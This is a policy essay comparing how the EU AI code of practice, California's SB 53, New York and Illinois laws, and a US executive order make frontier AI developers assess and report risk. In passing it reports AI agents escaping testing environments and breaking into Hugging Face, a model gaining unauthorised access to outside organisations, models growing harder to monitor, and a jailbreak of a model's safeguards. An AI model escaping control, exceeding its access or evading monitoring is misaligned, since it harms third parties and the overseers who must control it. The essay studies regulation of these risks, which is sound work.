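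The next step is analysis, for which the chapter sets fairly demanding test standards. Tests must give accurate results in the test setting, provide some evidence of the model's behaviour outside it, and be repeatable by others. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is no riskier than one that serves as a safe reference. A reference model must either predate the code or have gone through the full assessment, which limits the drift that comes from comparing each model only with its predecessor.

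The company still chooses the tasks, the comparison group and how to express the result. It can give the probability of a particular amount of damage in euros, or only the word "moderate". Two companies with identical evidence could therefore send the AI Office estimates that it cannot compare.

Most of these steps must be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. This definition has the advantage of changing over time, so when somebody invents a better test, every signatory has to catch up without anyone amending the code. But the definition is also relative, so if the best available test cannot detect a model that hides its abilities, a company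 that runs it meets the requirement and still does not know whether its model is dangerous.

#### Deciding what is acceptable

The company must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, and the code leaves this step the most open. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. It must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model. The chapter does not specify where any tier should lie or how wide the margin should be.

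Suppose one company sets its biological tier at a doubling of a novice's chance of success and another sets it at a fivefold increase. Both then test models that triple the chance. Only the first company has crossed its tier and must add whatever safeguards its framework requires there. Both have followed the procedure, and the AI Office can object only by arguing that the second company's justification is inadequate.

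The code does specify what happens if the company finds the risk unacceptable. The company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. Depending on the case, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This binds the company to the risk tiers it has written down, even when a release date approaches. It can revise the framework, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version.

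#### Safeguards and reports

The chapter treats two kinds of safeguard very differently. Safety mitigations, which stop people from misusing the model or the model from misbehaving, must be "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" against attempts to bypass them. The company can choose from examples such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and restricting access to vetted users.

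Security mitigations, which stop people stealing the model, are far more precise. They must at least withstand outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The company must encrypt the model's parameters in transit with at least 256-bit security and review who has access to them at least every six months. It may replace the listed measures only with alternatives that achieve the same objective. The code can be specific here because it could borrow norms that computer security has had decades to develop.

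Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report gives the test results, a detailed justification for proceeding and the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can look at some of the raw evidence. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. The public may see much less, because the company has to publish summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

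The code sets exact deadlines for a company's first report of a serious incident. The company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A regulator can check whether the company met these deadlines without any theory of AI risk.

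### Signatories and everyone else

In April 2026 the Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small, and the safety chapter may never apply to them. The chapter's chairs wrote it assuming that only about five to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk.

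xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta is the most prominent absentee, and DeepSeek is not on the list either. Meta did accept a different EU code in the summer of 2026, as De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported, but that one concerns the labelling of AI-made content.

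A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In practice, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the company has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures achieve compliance. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, whether or not they signed.

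The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign can choose its own methods, but it has to persuade officials who already have a detailed model of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The AI Office will find it hard to judge an alternative "adequate" without comparing it with the chapter, so the code probably influences even companies that rejected it.

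### What the AI Office can do

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect only on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers form a rough sequence.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess whether a provider complies, or when the scientific panel makes a well-supported request | Supply the documents and answers by the stated deadline |
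| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Give access to the model, including source code if the Commission requests it |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate", with an extra condition for risk mitigation | Change its practices, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fines (Article 101) | When a provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

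The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, since above that level 3% of turnover is the larger amount.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention Article 55, which covers systemic risk. To make a company reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or recalling a model does not contain this condition, and the Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55 without meeting it. Still, the ordinary remedy for an unsafe model depends on the AI Office's ability to test the model or find experts who can.

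A provider can also offer its own commitments during talks with the AI Office. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. This would quickly produce a precise requirement for one company, although that company would have proposed the wording.

### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. The Spanish blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than thirty recipients and followed two tracks, one on safety and one on copyright and transparency. The office has also opened channels for complaints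 and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By late November the Commission had sent further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They cover how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

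Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires providers to address risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, and the code applies throughout a model's life, including before release. If the agent that escaped ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could rely on the exclusion. The AI Office could answer that a provider's duties would do little good if they began only after the dangerous part of testing was over.

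Critics want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the Future Society and other campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Some of the delay comes from the law, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model for compliance only after it has asked for information and found it insufficient. But the office can investigate a systemic risk without that step, and agents breaking into outside organisations would seem to justify such an investigation. Four months is also a short time to build a case that will survive in court.

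Staffing is the more lasting worry. When the code came out, the chairs of its safety chapter backed a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They praised the existing staff but said there were too few of them. They recommended that the Commission copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts well above normal government rates and recruits them in person in California. They also complained that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". By November 2026 the office was doing at least part of that work, presenting reviews of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to its advisory bodies.

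### Narrowing one open term

The Commission can also make the code more precise without amending it. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the code's Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report addresses how to interpret the commitment and what providers should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which was judged most in need of clarification.

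Measure 8.1 requires companies to "clearly define" four responsibilities: overseeing the management of systemic risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. Each company allocates these roles "as suitable" for its structure.

The report applies the usual methods of European legal interpretation: literal (the ordinary meaning of the words), systematic (the surrounding text and related law), and teleological (the purpose of the provision). It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect.

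For example, Measure 8.1 suggests that a company's head of research should not also be the executive who monitors systemic risk. The words "clearly define" do not rule out combining the roles, since a company can clearly give one person two jobs. But the measure also describes an arrangement that automatically satisfies it, in which the monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. The measure's purpose supports the same reading, because people are poor checks on their own work. Proportionality might justify some flexibility for a company with twenty employees.

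The report then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A company can follow a checklist and an official can inspect it, which brings this part of the code closer to a technical standard, though without the same legal force. The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that even its formal guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

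This method works for Commitment 8 because companies have long divided up responsibility for risk, and lawyers can draw on that experience. It would be much less useful for the word "acceptable", because lawyers can't work out from the text, its context or its purpose how much help with a biological weapon a model may give.

### Whether companies are marking their own work

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. Providers set the criteria and decide which of their judgments to disclose. Her examples come from public documents. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it declined. This was a cautious choice about which error to risk, but the document presents it like any other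 technical detail. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway.

She argues that more expertise would not solve this, because outside experts still grade a model against the provider's standard. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where providers must make such judgments. Providers would have to record what they decided at each point and why, and the office could then see which companies were outliers.

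The objection is accurate about the present position but understates what the law allows. The code requires providers to justify their tiers, so a provider that justifies them badly has failed to follow the code. Following the code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, and providers have a duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks regardless of their own frameworks. The AI Office can therefore reject a criterion as too lax. It can also run its own tests under Article 92, with its own tasks and comparisons, and it receives unredacted frameworks from all the signatories. If four companies set their biological tier at a doubling of a novice's chances and another sets it at a fivefold increase, the office can demand that the outlier explain the difference.

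Comparing companies does not work when all of them are lax in the same way. Martino Lena's list would not help much there, since it would show that the companies made the same choice but not that the choice was wrong. To reject a criterion that the whole industry uses, the AI Office would have to defend its own view of how much risk is too much. The Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act and has unlimited jurisdiction over the penalties (Recital 169). A company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would argue that nobody had told it where the limit was. The Commission's case would be much stronger if it had published its view of an acceptable tier before the company released the model.

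## How US state laws make developers' own safety plans binding

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its framework, but the law gives no official the European Commission's power to argue that a company has set its safety tiers too low. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, which start to take effect in 2027.

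### What a developer must do in California

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than that needs no safety framework, although it must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents.

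A large developer first writes its framework and publishes it on its website. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights. Another topic is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a technical standard could enter the frameworks without a change in the law.

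The framework concerns only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers help with weapons, evasion of control, and cyberattacks or crimes such as extortion that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government and falls in a company's share price.

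By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full version for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

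Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
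- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a developer fails to publish or report required information, makes a materially misleading statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of $1.5 billion. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a court may have to decide whether a developer that skips the same test for three models has broken the law once or three times.

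### Following a plan and having an adequate one

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the final text, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a developer could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it does not use any.

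In a hypothetical case, one large developer is careful and another is careless. The careful developer promises in its framework to commission four outside trials of biological uplift before every release, and to hold back any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. One contractor runs late, and the company releases its model after three trials, all of which found little uplift. The careless developer promises that its staff will question each model for an afternoon and that its chief executive will then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it keeps that promise.

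Because these laws hold developers to their own safety plans, a careful developer that falls short of a strict plan breaks the law and could pay up to $1 million, while a careless one that follows a weak plan complies, even if its model is far more dangerous.

The attorney general could argue that the careless developer's framework omits one of the ten required topics, or that the developer made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, for example by describing an afternoon of questions as rigorous testing. But an honest description of a weak plan is not misleading, and the statute exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

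California's legislature had passed a test of adequacy once, in the 2024 bill that preceded SB 53. That bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost regardless of their use, and that regulation should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" would have been open-ended and therefore uncertain, but it would have applied to careless developers.

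SB 53 also became less demanding on its way through the legislature. The version described in the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis required a developer to describe its protocol "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments. It also required a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons. Neither requirement is in the final text. They would have made a poor plan much easier to recognise, although they would not have set a minimum standard for plans to meet.

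#### The incentive to promise less

Each specific promise in a developer's framework adds to the number of violations the developer should expect. If a framework contains *k* checkable promises per model, the developer releases *r* models a year, and it breaks each promise with probability *q*, the expected number of violations is *k* × *r* × *q* a year. With 40 promises, six models and a 2% failure rate, that is 4.8 violations. If the developer rewrites the framework to contain only ten checkable promises, the expected number falls to 1.2, even though its conduct has not improved.

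The fines alone give a developer little reason to rewrite its framework. At the maximum penalty, the rewrite would save $3.6 million a year, which is under 1% of revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. A public lawsuit accusing the developer of breaking its safety promises probably costs more. The fines also give a developer little reason to keep an expensive promise. If delaying a release would cost it $50 million, it could break the promise, pay the maximum fine and lose less money.

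Other pressures keep frameworks from becoming empty. Customers, employees and journalists can read them, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice must justify their risk tiers to the AI Office. A company that uses one framework in both places therefore cannot make it as thin as California would allow. Companies that did not sign or do not operate in Europe face less of this pressure.

SB 53 puts few limits on how large developers revise their frameworks. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need approval for the change, even if the change weakens the framework. The 30 days appear to run from the change itself, so a developer might be able to relax a threshold, release a model under the new version and publish that version weeks later. The attorney general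 could argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes another, but the statute does not settle the question.

The duty to justify a change has some value. A developer that drops outside trials from its framework has to give a public reason, and a materially misleading reason is itself a violation. Critics can also compare the old and new versions. They could do the same with voluntary frameworks, but a company could then quietly stop following its framework without changing the text, which SB 53 makes unlawful.

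### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 but obtained the legislature's agreement to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote in a memorandum that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which is a common objection to placeholder requirements. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 addressed this objection by bringing the Act closer to SB 53, under which developers supply the specifics themselves.

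A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no equivalent office. The only comparable power in California's bill was the attorney general's authority to update which developers the bill covered, and legislators removed that power. Cal OES can adopt regulations under SB 53, but only to let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. If New York's office decides that frameworks are too vague, it may be able to require more detail. Whether it could also set a minimum level of safety will depend on how broadly courts interpret its authority.

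From 2028, Illinois will require developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of the three state laws to require annual independent audits. New York's legislature had passed a similar clause, but it was dropped in negotiations, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A California Assembly committee had proposed audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators dropped them too.

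| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Main bodies | Cal OES receives reports; the attorney general sues | An office in the Department of Financial Services supervises; the attorney general can sue | The attorney general enforces |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
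| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, against the developer's own framework |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York penalties and deadline come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, distinguishes Illinois's framework and audit duties from the provisions that start in 2027. Particle News reported the Illinois deadline when the bill passed, and said that reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

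An Illinois auditor would quickly find that the careful developer had paid for only three of the four trials its framework promises. The same auditor would confirm that the careless developer's staff had spent the promised afternoon with the model, and would give that company a clean report. Investors and the public might take that report as evidence that the model is safe.

Audits also give developers more reason to promise less. If the attorney general would otherwise learn of one broken promise in ten, the developer with 4.8 expected violations a year would face a case roughly every two years. With an auditor who finds every violation, it would face almost five cases a year. To avoid this, the developer can either keep its promises or make fewer of them. Audits would mostly push companies towards keeping their promises if there were a legal minimum, but without one the result depends on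 how much a company gains from being trusted. An audited promise may be worth more than an unaudited one to a developer that sells to banks and hospitals, which may be partly why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill while trade groups criticised it.

### California's first year

Several large developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect, and the legislature described publishing them as an industry best practice. The law made these frameworks enforceable by the state. Within six weeks, a watchdog group made the first public allegation of a breach, accusing OpenAI of violating the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the allegation and that the state would not confirm or deny an investigation.

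The public cannot tell from official figures how many incidents companies have reported. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts reports through a confidential portal on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center web page, and SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES must produce anonymised summaries of them every year from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers.

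The most important enforcement action so far relies on older law. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public", and that the attack was foreseeable because the company knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an exploitable environment.

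OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the steps OpenAI has taken since July include strengthening its safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But he is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, whereas the only sanction SB 53 provides for a broken framework is a fine. More importantly, a nuisance claim lets the state argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, whatever the company had promised,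 and a judge would decide after the event what OpenAI should have done.

The break-in also shows the limits of SB 53's reporting duty. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint, and gained access to five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face. There are no reports of death or injury, so the incident does not fit the law's loss-of-control category. It might fit the deception category if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute each part of that test. The July 2025 version of the bill also counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which would have been much easier to apply to an attack on another company's servers.

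### Whether the law generates useful evidence

The best defence of SB 53 is that its main purpose is to gather information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a way to avoid both legislating too early and waiting too long. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Governments can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules. On this view, it would have been a mistake to fix a pass mark in 2025 based on what was known then.

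These observers have a stake in the subject. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report on which legislators based SB 53, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor, helped lead the group that produced the report. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another of the writers now works for Cal OES. They know the law's design unusually well, and they write that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

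SB 53 develops the "trust" half of "trust but verify" much more than the "verify" half. It does not require anyone outside a company to check whether the company has followed its framework. Cal OES reviews the incidents that companies choose to classify as reportable, but it has no power under the statute to test a model or inspect a laboratory. SB 1047 would have required independent audits and let the attorney general demand unredacted safety records.

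Whistleblowers are the main check that remains. Employees whose job is to assess or address critical risks are well placed to notice a skipped test. They can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. But legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, and contractors run many of the outside evaluations that a developer might promise in its framework.

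The lawsuit suggests how much voluntary disclosure can miss. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of those cases public, about a third. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the investigators' allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than published material, blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's claims in a contested case, but if a company can give so little to an attorney general with a subpoena, its voluntary summaries are unlikely to contain much that it would prefer to keep private.

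Developers' reports are also hard to compare. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The reporting is mandatory, but developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so their reports are no easier to compare than those under the EU code. The reports are more useful for following one company over time, because they can show that it has dropped a test or moved a threshold, and its justification may explain why. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. A common template for reporting results would improve the evidence without requiring agreement on a pass mark.

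California's law requires one regular review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, whether outsiders can verify this, and whether the definitions match federal and international ones. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. The legislature decides whether to act on the recommendations. The review does not have to cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, or what a framework must achieve. If the first year's reports showed that every developer's thresholds were too high, the department would not have to recommend lower ones.

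## How the US federal government reviews models under unpublished criteria

When federal officials review frontier models, they decide how much risk is too much, and they have not published their criteria. They act under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and under older powers such as export controls. Under the EU's code and California's law, developers make that decision themselves, and someone outside the company can read what they decided.

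### The order, step by step

CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2026) reproduces the order with comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The order gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
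2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on reaches that level. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

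The government's 30 days with the model come before the trusted partners get it, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have it before public release. The public release could therefore come much later than 30 days after the government first gets access. An abandoned draft of the order allowed 90 days, which some industry officials had called too long.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. It also includes the standard executive-order clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer can therefore decline the review without breaching the order, but one that takes part cannot use the order to hold the government to 30 days.

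The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The review covers only models that a company plans to release. CNAS researcher James Sanders warns that this could encourage companies to keep more of their models for internal use.

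### Two interventions before the framework was ready

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

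The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days off the market.

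Anthropic has an interest in making the flaw look minor. But if its comparison is right, the government forced one model off the market over an ability that customers could still buy elsewhere. The government also intervened over how well Fable 5's safeguards stopped people from using that ability, while the order's benchmark measures only what a model can do.

Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. The government may have disagreed, or may have used a different test.

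The second intervention came before a release, when two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and released the model generally on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

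#### Whether the government regularly blocks releases

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The group, which campaigns for federal minimum standards, gives no source for the claim. The public record supports "unspecified criteria", but "regularly" is harder to support because the documented cases by then were one 19-day withdrawal and one 13-day delay.

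Other releases add little to the count. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, but she mentions no delay. In September, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) attributes this to OpenAI's wish to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities and does not mention a government request. There may be cases that neither side has disclosed, since a developer can postpone a launch after a phone call without leaving a public record.

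### What companies saw in August

Both interventions came before agencies had finished the voluntary framework, so they offer little evidence of how it works. The White House reported that it had met the 1 August deadline, and three days later it went through the text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that they had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final text.

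Outsiders know about the framework's content from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national security risk", but it does not clearly define either phrase. "National security risk" could cover much more than the cyber abilities in the order. Several officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. The White House encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

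During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it, and limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the limit on access as applying to the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company would lose the use of its best model for up to a month, which matters a great deal if it uses its models to build the next ones. The review would also partly close the gap that Sanders identified, because the company could not freely use the model internally while the government tested it.

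The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed this to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Axios adds that the text disclaims any restriction on open models after release. One practical reason is that many leading open models are Chinese, and a voluntary scheme gives their developers no reason to take part. Open models are also less capable than the best closed ones, which makes their exclusion less serious. But their developers keep improving them, and if an open model later matches a closed model that the government thought worth reviewing, it will be released to everyone without a review.

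The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers, who has access to the text, and whether developers may share models with foreign governments. No publication had been reported by early December.

### Judgement in place of a criterion

For now, the officials handling each case decide how much cyber ability is too much and how strong the safeguards must be. This has an advantage over open-ended duties that courts interpret, because officials can decide before harm occurs. They can also respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

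Unlike a court, the officials have not published reasons that could guide the next company. A developer that studied the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases would learn that officials worry about cyber abilities and respond to new safeguards, but not how strong those safeguards had to be. Each developer has to find out for itself, which burdens both the companies and the officials, who must answer the same questions again. Standards bodies also have no published criteria to turn into a standard.

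#### The case for secrecy

Some parts of a cyber test should be secret. Publishing an exercise built on an unpatched software flaw would show attackers where to look. Publishing a detailed table of results could show them which model is best at a particular kind of attack.

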